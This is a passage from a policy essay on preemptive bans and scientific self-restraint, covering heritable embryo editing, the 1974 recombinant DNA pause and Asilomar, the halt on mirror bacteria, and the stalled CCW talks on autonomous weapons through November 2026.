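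*Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) gives three main reasons for a moratorium: this lack of need, unproven safety and unresolved ethical questions. Supporters answer that the strict count understates the need. Amato gives the example of an older woman who produces only one or two usable embryos in each round of treatment and might have to discard them all. Repairing them could spare her many more rounds. However, clinics would have to edit embryos before they could test them, so they would also inject embryos that had nothing wrong with them.

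Berry, who wants enhancement, agrees with the opponents that editing would do little against disease. His slide in Berkeley read "Germline Genetic Modification is Only for Enhancement". If he is right, investors could recover their money only from enhancement, a use rejected in nearly every scientific statement. Enhancement may also not work, because traits such as intelligence depend on hundreds or thousands of genes, and Egli told Zimmer that scientists could probably change no more than three to five in one embryo.

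Opponents also worry about pressure on parents. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, expects that many people would use editing reluctantly, because others were doing so. He imagines a parent who has suffered racial discrimination and feels obliged to change a child's skin colour. Supporters tend to answer that parents and their doctors should decide, as they do about other fertility treatments.

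The American law professor Kerry Macintosh opposes the moratorium. Macintosh argues that people already favour the status quo and remember bad news, such as the He Jiankui case, and that a moratorium would strengthen both tendencies. It would then prevent the consensus that is supposed to end it, according to a summary in BioEdge (2025). Macintosh would leave the matter to experts and regulators. This is a real difficulty with asking for consensus, but the argument depends on the assumption that an unbiased public would approve. People might also withhold agreement because they have thought about heritable editing and do not want it.

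### When the danger falls

Since 2015, the most widely shared reason for restraint has been that heritable editing is unsafe, and the statements that give this reason also encourage research to make it safer. In 2020 Egli found that CRISPR had "absolutely catastrophic consequences" in embryos. Six years later his laboratory edited embryos without damaging the target chromosomes. The laboratory will next look for ways to avoid mosaicism, perhaps the largest remaining technical objection. Nucleus Genomics, an embryo-screening company that eventually wants to offer editing, will help pay for the experiments.

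Each improvement in gene editing removes a reason for the ban and attracts people who want to end it. Manhattan Genomics said it was lobbying to revise the budget rider before any heritable editing product was close to ready. Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan have now challenged another common objection, that heritable edits are permanent. They argue that emerging ways to reverse an edit undercut the prohibition, according to *Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical* (2026).

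As gene editing becomes safer, opponents have to rely more on their other objections, about which people disagree. Baltimore opposed a moratorium and Lander wanted one, but both thought in 2019 that nobody should edit a baby yet. If the technique had been safe, they would have disagreed about that too, or at least had to say what else they required. In a 2020 Pew survey of 20 countries, majorities in every country approved of editing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease. Yet majorities in 16 of those countries also called research on gene editing a misuse of technology, so the approval may not be very firm.

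A moratorium could give people time to settle these disagreements. Hurlbut credits the American rider with having "held a line" while they talked, but thinks scientists are losing interest in the discussion. The danger of the procedure may be partly why, because while everyone agrees that it is unsafe, nobody has to decide whether it would be right if it were safe. Researchers have made much more visible progress on the 2015 committee's first condition, safety and efficacy, than anyone has on its second, broad societal consensus.

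The ethicist Boy Vijlbrief relates heritable gene editing to the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, a society can still control a technology but knows too little to choose good rules. By the time it knows enough, people depend on the technology and it is harder to control. Vijlbrief told Undark that there should be a point in between at which a society knows enough and can still act, and that heritable editing may soon reach it.

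The safety argument against heritable editing will not disappear quickly, because laboratory work alone cannot prove the technique safe. Ana Iltis, a bioethicist at Wake Forest University, warns that some harms might appear only after birth, and others might take a generation to appear. Supporters face the reverse of Mahan's objection to banning gas shells, since nobody can show that the technique is safe without first creating edited children. A regulator that demanded full proof would therefore never approve it, while one that accepted good animal data might approve it within years.

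A rule can also avoid the problem by resting on a principle other than safety. The Oviedo Convention forbids heritable edits whether or not they are safe, so better tools do not weaken the case for it. But governments have to share the principle before they will accept such a rule, and the United States, China and Britain, where much of the research takes place, have never joined the convention. Most company founders have offered narrower assurances. In an interview excerpted in Genetic Literacy Project's *Viewpoint* (2026), Tie was asked whether she would always oppose enhancement and replied, "Right now, the technology is not ready for that."

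## Scientists who stopped their own work: recombinant DNA and mirror bacteria

Biologists have twice stopped work that they were doing or hoped to do themselves, whereas most of the scientists who called for moratoria on gene-edited babies had no plans to make one. In 1974, biologists suspended some experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different organisms, and they resumed most of them the following year. Since 2024, biologists in several countries have given up the goal of making mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life.

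Nobody has made a mirror bacterium. Mirror bacteria come closest to being a technology stopped before it was built, but the restraint is recent and mostly voluntary.

### The 1974 letter

In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was learning to join DNA from different sources, including a virus that can cause tumours. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried about what would happen if the tumour genes got into *E. coli*, a bacterium that is widely used in laboratories and also lives in the human gut. Berg had not planned to put them into bacteria, but he held off because he could not be sure his staff were safe. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* adds that many newcomers to the field were biochemists, who thought of viruses as chemical reagents and were not used to taking a microbiologist's precautions.

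By the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had given *E. coli* working genes for resistance to an antibiotic. Other scientists began asking for the materials, and some wanted to do the kind of tumour virus experiment that Berg had given up, according to Time's *Doomsday*. Berg recalled being "really shocked".

The National Academy of Sciences asked Berg for advice, and he formed a committee. Its eleven members, including Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, published a letter in *Science* on 26 July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). They asked scientists everywhere to join them in deferring two types of experiment:

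1. giving bacteria new kinds of antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins;
2. joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria.

The committee asked only for care with a third type of experiment, putting animal DNA into bacteria. The pause on the other two types was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. The committee also asked for an international meeting early the next year. It admitted that its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

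Recombinant DNA had therefore already reached the stage of laboratory demonstration. The letter was preemptive only about particular experiments.

### Asilomar and the containment rules

About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California, along with several lawyers and 16 journalists. The scientists decided, though not unanimously, that most of the work should resume under safeguards. The organisers conceded in their summary, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), that the hazards were extremely difficult to evaluate. The scientists therefore relied on the letter's other condition, a way to stop the molecules from spreading.

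It sorted experiments by estimated risk and matched each group to a level of containment.

| Estimated risk | What the experiment might produce | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Nothing beyond hazards that scientists can already assess | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking |
| Low | A new kind of organism, but probably no more harmful than the old one | Restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates sprays |
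| Moderate | An organism with real potential to cause disease or ecological disruption | Gloves, lower air pressure inside the laboratory, weakened bacteria |
| High | An organism that could do severe harm | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste |

A few experiments stayed off limits, including work with DNA from the most dangerous germs. Berg and colleagues described the risk ratings as interim, to be raised or lowered as scientists gained experience.

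The organisers trusted biological barriers most, meaning bacteria too weak to live outside a laboratory. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, included these barriers in its July 1976 guidelines. For some experiments it required a strain so weakened that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive in the environment. For the strictest grade, scientists also had to test the weakening by feeding the bacteria to animals.

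The guidelines included a provision for amending them. Within a few years, experience showed that the dangers were minimal, as many scientists had expected, and the NIH relaxed the rules. Companies later used recombinant bacteria to make human insulin.

### Why laboratories complied

Many scientists protested the 1974 letter, but the National Library of Medicine states that the pause was "universally observed". This can be known only for laboratories that worked openly. At about the same time, the Soviet Union was setting up Biopreparat, its disguised weapons organisation, and outsiders could not see what its biologists were doing.

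Open laboratories could easily comply with the pause on certain recombinant DNA experiments. The technique was so new that few groups could use it, and the leaders of several had signed the letter calling for the pause. The NIH funded the vast majority of American projects and could withdraw its money from anyone who defied the pause. Scientists could still use the technique for other experiments. The pause lasted about seven months, and scientists knew from the start that a meeting would decide what came next. Waiting put them at little disadvantage because their competitors were waiting too.

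The 2015 summit on gene editing set conditions for going ahead but did not say who would decide whether they had been met. The 1974 committee on recombinant DNA left that decision to a meeting. This made the pause easier to accept, but it also let the people who wanted to do the experiments decide when they were safe.

Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the pause, although the consequences went far beyond their expertise. Other critics argued that the scientists had set the terms to avoid outside regulation. The Asilomar organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda, which left laboratory safety, the subject on which biologists could most easily claim authority. The letter had also asked for oversight by the NIH, whose committees the scientists already knew. Congress considered several bills to control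 the research but passed none. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard and MIT had laboratories, insisted on its own review and passed an ordinance in 1977.

Critics are right that self-regulation kept most outside regulation away. But scientists who cared only about their freedom could have said nothing, and they probably wouldn't have invited journalists. The scientists were right that the danger was small, although they restarted the work before anyone had measured it.

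### What mirror bacteria would be

Many molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Living things build their DNA from right-handed components and their proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse all of them. Evolution could not produce one from existing life, because it proceeds in small steps and would have to reverse everything at once. A mirror bacterium could therefore come only from a laboratory. In November 2026 *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that none existed and estimated that scientists might be able to make one in 10 to 30 years.

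Mirror organisms once attracted enthusiasm. According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis, in their book *Regenesis*, expected them to have no effect on other life. Industry could use them without fear of viral infection, and scientists could experiment on them in isolation.

In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a team that hoped to design and build mirror cells and use them safely, according to *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026). Chinese and European funders supported related work. Also in 2019, the foundation Open Philanthropy began paying Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, to study biological dangers that included mirror life, according to Ornes's *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*.

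Two chemists warned in *Science* in 1992 that mirror organisms would have "built-in immunity to attack from normal life", but nobody assessed the danger thoroughly for another three decades.

### The 2024 warning

In December 2024, 38 scientists, including Church and Esvelt, published *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) in *Science*, with a 299-page technical report. Some members of the group had a long-term goal of creating mirror bacteria. Kate Adamala, the first author, had worked towards a mirror cell but gave it up the year before, according to The Express Tribune's *'Mirror bacteria' synthesis could pose threat to humanity, experts warn*.

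The same property that had made mirror organisms seem safe now alarmed the scientists. Living things recognise each other's molecules largely by shape, and a left-handed molecule may fit a right-handed detector as badly as a left hand fits a right glove. Immune cells normally cut up foreign proteins and display the pieces to activate other immune cells. Experiments show that mirror proteins resist this cutting and do not reliably trigger antibody production.

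Ordinary bacteria constantly get into the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy immune system clears them. Adamala and colleagues feared it would fail to clear mirror bacteria, which could then multiply until they killed their host. They thought the immune systems of animals and plants would have similar trouble.

Outside the body, the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror ones, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to consume them. Mirror bacteria could not use some food because it has the wrong handedness, but the authors concluded that many environments contain enough nutrients without handedness to support them. With few natural enemies, they might spread through ecosystems like an invasive species. Medicines could protect some people, but nobody could treat every wild plant and animal.

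The authors called their analysis "necessarily uncertain" and wrote that most of them had begun as sceptics. They concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that the danger was not extraordinary.

They also rejected Asilomar's solution of weakened strains and air locks, because they feared that one escape of mirror bacteria could be irreversible. Those precautions were good enough in 1975 for organisms whose escape would probably have done limited damage. Scientists could build a mirror bacterium too weak to survive outside the laboratory, but it might evolve to overcome that weakness, or somebody might make an error. Even if neither happened, others could copy the method and leave out the safeguard.

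Adamala and other synthetic biologists could give up the goal of creating mirror bacteria without losing much. The bacteria might have been used to produce mirror molecules, but chemists can make those directly, and the J. Craig Venter Institute's *Risks of mirror bacteria* describes interest in the organisms as "currently academic". The Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts mirror bacteria with nuclear weapons, which gave their owners a strategic advantage and which some people hoped to use for digging.

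### What followed

Scientists and officials discussed the warning at many meetings. The British government's science office convened experts in January 2025, and conferences followed in Paris in June and Manchester in September, according to *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards*. In September, Germany's biosafety commission endorsed the recommendations of Adamala and colleagues. *Mirror life at the crossroads* describes a symposium on regulation held by synthetic biologists in Japan.

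Several of the authors set up the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund to organise such discussions. The US National Academies held a workshop at the fund's request and published the proceedings as *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), which records what participants said, not the academies' own conclusions.

At a February 2025 conference marking fifty years since Asilomar, nearly 100 people signed a statement against creating mirror life, according to Think Global Health. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium.

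Funders' policies vary in strength. Several American funders have said they will not pay for research aimed at creating mirror life, or have told the synthetic biologists they support to avoid enabling it. UKRI, Britain's public research funder, has only listed mirror biology among topics with "potential misuse risk". NTI's *Risky Business* proposes that funders coordinate through an existing compact, so that a scientist refused by one could not simply go to another.

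As of February 2026, no major scientific body had imposed a moratorium. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, told Ireland he was disappointed, because a promise not to pursue mirror life directly seemed to him "a simple ask".

### Where to draw the line

Proponents of a ban want to keep mirror molecules legal. The body breaks these molecules down slowly and often reacts to them less, so drugs made from them can last longer. Dozens of these drugs are in development for cancer, infections and other diseases. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) states that mirror molecules "are not a focus of concern", while mirror life "raises significant concerns". The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers, in a brief summarised by the United Nations University, rate the risk from the molecules as low and the risk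 from self-replicating mirror life as "extraordinarily high".

Sebastian Oehm, who helped write the 2024 warning and co-founded a company that works on mirror molecules, thinks this debate is easier than most about dual use because the useful molecules are distinct from the dangerous bacteria. But there are many steps between the two, as he acknowledged in BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, and people disagree about which step is too far.

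Much of the argument is about the mirror ribosome. Ribosomes assemble a cell's proteins. A mirror version could produce mirror drugs much faster, but it would also be an important part of a mirror cell. Some scientists regard building one as a red line. Fady would rather nobody made one, though he could accept it if its makers never put it into a cell.

Adamala and colleagues proposed two kinds of rule. One forbids research aimed at creating a mirror bacterium. Like the general purpose criterion in the Biological Weapons Convention, it does not go out of date, but it depends on what scientists intend. The other forbids certain advanced components, such as a complete mirror genome, whatever their purpose. Inspectors could apply this rule more easily, but someone would have to revise it as methods changed.

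Oehm would draw the line well short of a living cell, because even a small breach is dangerous when the line is close to disaster. Gérard Escher, an adviser at the Geneva foundation GESDA, prefers clear, narrow red lines to frameworks meant to anticipate every danger, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026). Oehm's and Escher's positions are compatible if the narrow line is drawn far enough from the danger.

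### Scientists who object

David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, doubts that mirror bacteria would be so dangerous. He points out that short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, and that several common antibiotics do not depend on handedness. He expects mirror organisms to be far less virulent than drug-resistant germs. He also told the American Association of Immunologists that the 2024 report should have included more about the immune system's ability to respond (AAI, 2025).

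The evidence is mixed. Ireland describes a computer simulation study, co-written by Fady, in which few existing antibiotics worked against mirror targets, but finds the claim about immune systems less certain. Fady's centre is offering grants to test that claim using only mirror molecules, so nobody would have to build an organism. The results could considerably strengthen or weaken the case for a ban, but they could not establish how a whole organism would behave in the wild.

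Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China accepts that nobody should create dangerous organisms but objects to restricting research now. In *Nature*, Zhu (2025) emphasised that a mirror cell is still far away. His group needed nearly four years to make one large piece of mirror protein, and nobody can yet assemble even an ordinary self-replicating cell from its parts. He argued that a ban today would be like banning recombinant DNA methods long before they produced insulin. He proposed waiting until somebody assembles an ordinary cell, because a mirror cell would still be much harder to make, which would leave time to write rules.

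Zhu has an interest in the outcome, because his laboratory has been trying to make a simplified mirror ribosome since 2016. So does Sven Klussmann, a biochemist and drug company founder, who said that "we should not restrict research too early", according to Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies*. But their interest is in mirror molecules, which the 2024 authors also want to protect. The disagreement is about components such as the ribosome.

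Zhu's comparison with insulin is a stronger argument against a broad ban than against the one proposed. The 1974 pause restricted the methods that later produced insulin, and it delayed work by a few months. A permanent ban on mirror bacteria would do more harm if they turned out to have an important use, but nobody has yet named one that lacks a substitute.

His checkpoint is riskier. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, warn that there are few reliable early signs and that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. Laws and treaties take years to write, so governments that waited for the checkpoint would be relying on the remaining laboratory work to take longer than the negotiations.

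The blog post *Mirror Life* argues that recombinant DNA, genetically modified crops and synthetic cells brought benefits but not the disasters people predicted. This history is a good reason to demand evidence for each new alarm, but it is little guide to how an organism with few natural enemies would behave, because none of those technologies produced one.

### How firm the restraint is

The halt has already changed the goals of some capable people. Several scientists wanted to build the technology and had public money to pursue it, whereas sceptics of early bans often say that such bans only stop things nobody able to build them wanted. These scientists were motivated mainly by curiosity, however, and the halt has not yet had to restrain anyone who expected a fortune or a military advantage.

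Nobody has yet been able to break a commitment not to make mirror bacteria, because nobody knows how to make them. They would not exist today even if the 2024 warning had never appeared. James Smith, director of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that people estimate making one would cost $500 million to $1 billion. A project of that size would need a large funder, so funders' refusals have some force for now. The UN's scientific advisers expect further progress to lower the cost and allow more kinds of people to try.

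Accounts differ on whether all work aimed at mirror bacteria has stopped. Two of the 2024 authors wrote in Think Global Health that, to their knowledge, it had. Kalra and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that some laboratories "have articulated the goal of constructing a viable mirror cell", though they may have meant past statements. Without declarations or inspections, outsiders have to rely on what laboratories tell them.

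The law adds little to the scientists' own restraint, because the Biological Weapons Convention would forbid mirror bacteria only as weapons, and most of the people who wanted to make them had peaceful purposes. Some specialists have suggested using the convention to ban mirror cells altogether, but its parties would have to agree that no peaceful purpose could justify making one. They have struggled for years to agree on much smaller changes.

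Kalra and colleagues want the United States to start on legislation and treaties now, and to work with China first. They also recommend that it commit never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects another country is doing so. Nixon could renounce biological weapons unilaterally because the United States had nuclear ones. The case for renouncing mirror bacteria unilaterally is different because, if the warnings are right, a country that built its own would only add to the danger it faced.

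## The attempt to ban autonomous weapons in advance

Campaigners have tried to extend the blinding laser precedent to AI. Since 2013, human rights groups and a growing number of governments have called for a protocol on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which also produced the laser protocol. In November 2026, after an all-night session in Geneva, the CCW's parties agreed only to keep talking for two more years.

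Some campaigners against autonomous weapons also want superintelligence banned. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which launched the Statement on Superintelligence, published an open letter against autonomous weapons in 2015 and has lobbied diplomats about them since.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Autonomous weapons "select and apply force to targets without human intervention", according to the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The Pentagon's similar definition, which Hammerton quotes in *LAWS Need Laws*, covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". Under both definitions, a person switches the weapon on but does not choose the specific target.

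Some autonomous weapons are old. Missile defences such as the American Aegis system can fire at incoming missiles faster than a person could approve each shot. The law scholar Rebecca Crootof complained that nobody had yet offered a coherent definition of autonomy in weapons. *The Killer Robots Are Here* (Crootof 2015) proposed one, under which armed forces were already using autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch wrote the same year that "fully autonomous" weapons, meaning those that attack without "meaningful human control", did not exist yet. British diplomats used an even narrower definition, reserving "autonomous" for machines with nearly human abilities.

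The ethicist Wendell Wallach, who supports a ban, illustrates the difficulty of defining autonomous weapons in *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. An army loads a walking robot with explosives and sends it by satellite navigation to an enemy outpost. Before the robot arrives, the outpost becomes a makeshift hospital, and the robot blows it up as programmed. A strict rule on human control would require someone to check the site just before the explosion. But commanders often cannot redirect a cruise missile after launch either, and states will not accept a definition that covers their existing missiles.

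### The comparison with blinding lasers

In November 2015 Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic sent CCW delegates a memorandum that presented the laser protocol as a model for a ban on autonomous weapons and drew five parallels between the two cases.

| Concern | Blinding lasers | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Public conscience | Many people found deliberate blinding abhorrent | Machines without compassion would decide whom to kill |
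| Danger to civilians | Cheap lasers could blind civilians in large numbers | Machines might mistake civilians for soldiers, or misjudge how much harm to civilians an attack justifies |
| Spread | Experts expected terrorists and repressive governments to get them | AI researchers expected them to reach the black market |
| Legal clarity | States disagreed about whether existing law forbade them | States disagree about whether existing law is enough |
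| Legitimate technology | Rangefinders and guidance lasers had to stay legal | Self-driving cars and remote-controlled drones would have to stay legal |

The appeal to public conscience has a legal basis in the Martens Clause, which dates from the Hague conference of 1899. It provides that people remain protected by "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that no treaty covers. Lawyers disagree about whether the clause can make a weapon unlawful by itself or is only a guide to interpreting other rules.

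The parallel about legal clarity is weaker than it looked. In 1995 India believed existing law already forbade blinding people on purpose and Argentina believed no law covered the subject, but both supported a protocol. Russia has since opposed writing new law on autonomous weapons on the grounds that existing law covers them.

Human Rights Watch conceded that blinding lasers were a single type of weapon that would not have changed warfare much, while autonomous weapons are a broad class that some people call the third revolution in warfare, after gunpowder and nuclear arms. It argued that these differences made a ban more urgent. That may be true, but they also made a ban harder to get. None of the five parallels between the two weapons directly compares how much armies wanted them, and the Pentagon's leaders had not wanted blinding lasers much.

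Human Rights Watch also asked for a ban on both development and use, which went further than the laser protocol. Crootof replied within weeks in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (Crootof, 2015). She agreed that autonomous weapons needed new rules, but objected that the memorandum had missed crucial distinctions between them and blinding lasers.

### A few lines of code

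Arms treaties usually restrict things people can count or measure, such as warheads or missile range. Wallach points out that autonomy is "a feature set" that engineers can add to almost any weapon, often with civilian components. The difference between a permitted robot and a forbidden one may be a few lines of code or a switch. The owner of a forbidden robot could remove the code before an inspection and put it back afterwards.

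Suppose a drone can find and follow a vehicle but needs its operator's permission to fire. A software update that removes this requirement would make it an autonomous weapon without changing the airframe, camera or warhead. Investigators who examined the wreckage after a strike might not be able to tell whether anyone had given permission. Wallach thinks this distinguishes autonomous weapons from blinding lasers, whose use is fairly easy to prove afterwards.

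Campaigners have offered two ways around the problem of definition. Wallach would start from the broad principle that machines should not make life-and-death decisions about people, then list exceptions such as missile defence. States could ask for more exceptions later but would have to take responsibility for keeping those weapons under control. The United Nations and the ICRC propose a narrower ban, which JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) describes as covering weapons whose effects the operator cannot predict and weapons that deliberately target people.

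The narrower proposal is closer to the laser protocol and would not affect missile defences. A ban on targeting people is also fairly clear. Predictability is harder to write into law because, as Wallach himself observes, it is a matter of degree.

To protect civilian research, Human Rights Watch proposed banning only work on technology that was useful exclusively for autonomous weapons or explicitly intended for them. Like the Biological Weapons Convention's general purpose criterion, this rule depends partly on purpose.

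Campaigners have a weaker answer to the problem of inspection. They say that the laser protocol had no inspectors either, and that a ban would stigmatise the weapons even for states that did not join. But stigma works only if somebody can discover violations. A large democracy would struggle to buy thousands of autonomous weapons and train soldiers to use them in secret, as the US Army found when Human Rights Watch published a list of laser programmes in 1995. A secretive government would find it much easier, and a government that expected its rivals to cheat would have less reason to join.

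### Why armies want them

A robot can take a soldier's place in danger, so some people regard its use as morally acceptable or even required. Wallach agrees that saving soldiers is a moral good but fears that governments would start wars more readily if they expected few casualties of their own. Autonomous weapons are also attractive because they are fast and do not depend on radio. In Ukraine, both armies jam the link between drones and their pilots, so each has a reason to build drones that can finish an attack alone.

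Human Rights Watch answered that no country would keep such an advantage for long. The more than 3,000 researchers who signed FLI's 2015 letter expected the weapons to become the "Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" because they would need no costly or rare materials. Experts at a 1991 ICRC meeting had made a similar argument about lasers, estimating that other countries would catch up with rich ones within 20 or 30 years. Human Rights Watch believes this argument helped persuade armies that they would be better off if nobody had laser weapons.

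The Nixon administration accepted a similar argument about biological weapons, but it had nuclear weapons to fall back on. The United States has no obvious substitute for a drone that keeps working when the enemy jams its radio. Wallach also notes that strategists dislike giving up options that less scrupulous enemies would keep. The argument about spread can also count against a ban. If anyone can assemble the weapon from civilian parts, a treaty will not keep it from armed groups, and states that sign the treaty may still face the weapon.

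### From expert meetings to the General Assembly

The CCW's parties held informal meetings on autonomous weapons each year from 2014 to 2016. Ninety-four states attended the 2016 meeting, and 19 had called for a preemptive ban by the end of that year. Wallach, who testified there, reported that the large military powers were more positive in public than in private. The United States said it would support a ban if the other members wanted one, but the leading powers privately made clear that they did not want one.

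A formal group of government experts began work in 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2019 the convention's parties endorsed eleven nonbinding guiding principles, and in 2021 their review conference failed to agree to negotiate a treaty.

Supporters then went to the UN General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. In December 2023 the Assembly passed its first resolution on the subject by 152 votes to 4. A second passed by 166 to 3 a year later and led to consultations in New York. In November 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee approved a third by 156 to 5. Russia and the United States voted against it, although the United States had supported the first. The resolutions were not binding, but few states opposed them. Secretary-General António Guterres had also asked for a treaty by 2026.

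The expert group in Geneva was drafting elements of a possible agreement in a "rolling text" that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised as the talks went on. According to ThePrint, the text proposed "context appropriate human judgment and control" over weapons that choose and attack targets themselves. The Pentagon's directive already required "appropriate levels" of human judgment, so the United States should not have found the wording hard to accept. By November 2025, 39 parties thought the text was ready for negotiation, and the ICRC (2025) agreed.

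The group adopted its final report by consensus in September 2026. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls the report "heavily watered-down". Human Rights Watch (2026), in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, also found that it fell short of the group's progress, but considered it good enough to start negotiations. At a meeting in New York that month, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said that the report was "not the ceiling, it is the floor" (Future of Life Institute, *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons*, 2026).

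### The November 2026 conference

The review conference, which had been hard to organise, opened in Geneva on 16 November. The Eastern European states had given up their turn to nominate a president, and Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks, thought few delegations wanted the job. A Swiss ambassador, Julien Thöni, eventually took it.

On 22 October, 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy, called for a strict mandate to negotiate. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises reporting by *The Guardian*, describes a plan led by Ireland for 25 days of talks in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama joined Ireland in leading the push for a binding treaty. Early in the week, a clear majority supported a slower plan to negotiate a binding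 protocol by 2028. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

Russia, the United States and Israel were among the states that opposed a timetable for a binding agreement. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the laws of war already applied. Britain had not supported the Irish statement.

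Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Once negotiations on the mandate began, supporters of a treaty gave up one phrase after another to keep Russia and the United States in the talks, as Løvold's account shows.

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; "protocol" or "instrument or instruments" |
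| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with both binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

By 2:00 on Saturday the text no longer promised a treaty, but Russia reportedly still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Delegates said in the corridors that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow allowing negotiations of any kind. The conference accepted the last version shortly before 5:00.

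Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, names Russia as the state that blocked formal negotiations. Løvold of Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, blames the United States as well. Both accounts are plausible, since Russia refused the final compromises and the United States had helped to weaken the text before that. Nobody can know whether the United States would have accepted the 2:00 version, because after Russia refused, it never had to decide.

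The expert group will meet in 2027 and 2028 to write the instrument. The parties will decide only after that whether it should be binding. Thöni called this a "significant step forward", given the consensus rule. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

### Was it already too late?

By 2026 the campaigners no longer described autonomous weapons as a future technology. The ICRC called them "already a reality". In a joint statement that August, quoted in ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*, Guterres and the ICRC's president said a race towards greater autonomy was "already well underway". Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, went further after the conference, saying in the institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) that the weapons "are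 killing innocent civilians and proliferating to bad actors".

ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) is more cautious, citing activists who said that armed drones able to strike targets independently had appeared in a few conflict zones but were not widely deployed. One possible early case is Libya, where a UN panel reported in 2021 that one side's drones could attack without a data link to an operator, but did not establish that they had killed anyone that way. Much of the AI used in recent wars helps people choose targets and, at least officially, leaves the decision to attack to them.

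These reports are hard to check because a drone that chose its own target looks, from the outside, like one whose pilot chose it. Compliance with a ban would be hard to verify for the same reason.

It is almost certainly too late to ban autonomous weapons before anyone uses one. Autonomous missile defences were already in use when the campaign began, though few campaigners want to ban those. A ban on weapons that hunt people without supervision could still come before they are in general use, and would therefore count as preemptive. But every army that buys such weapons in the meantime will have something to lose from a ban, and the expert group's two years of talks may not produce a ban.

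In 2015 Human Rights Watch expected fully autonomous weapons within "years, not decades", and it seems to have been right. Governments therefore had a clear warning and more than ten years to act on it. They had ignored early warnings about blinding lasers too, until the first real products helped the campaign against them. Real autonomous weapons have also made the danger obvious, and far more states now want a treaty. Russia and the United States still do not, because they can see that the weapons are useful.

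### Taking the issue elsewhere

Tegmark urged frustrated states to take the issue "to an assembly where their voices will be heard", and Løvold expects them to pursue a treaty outside the CCW. They could do so through the General Assembly, where a majority can start negotiations, or at a conference of their own.

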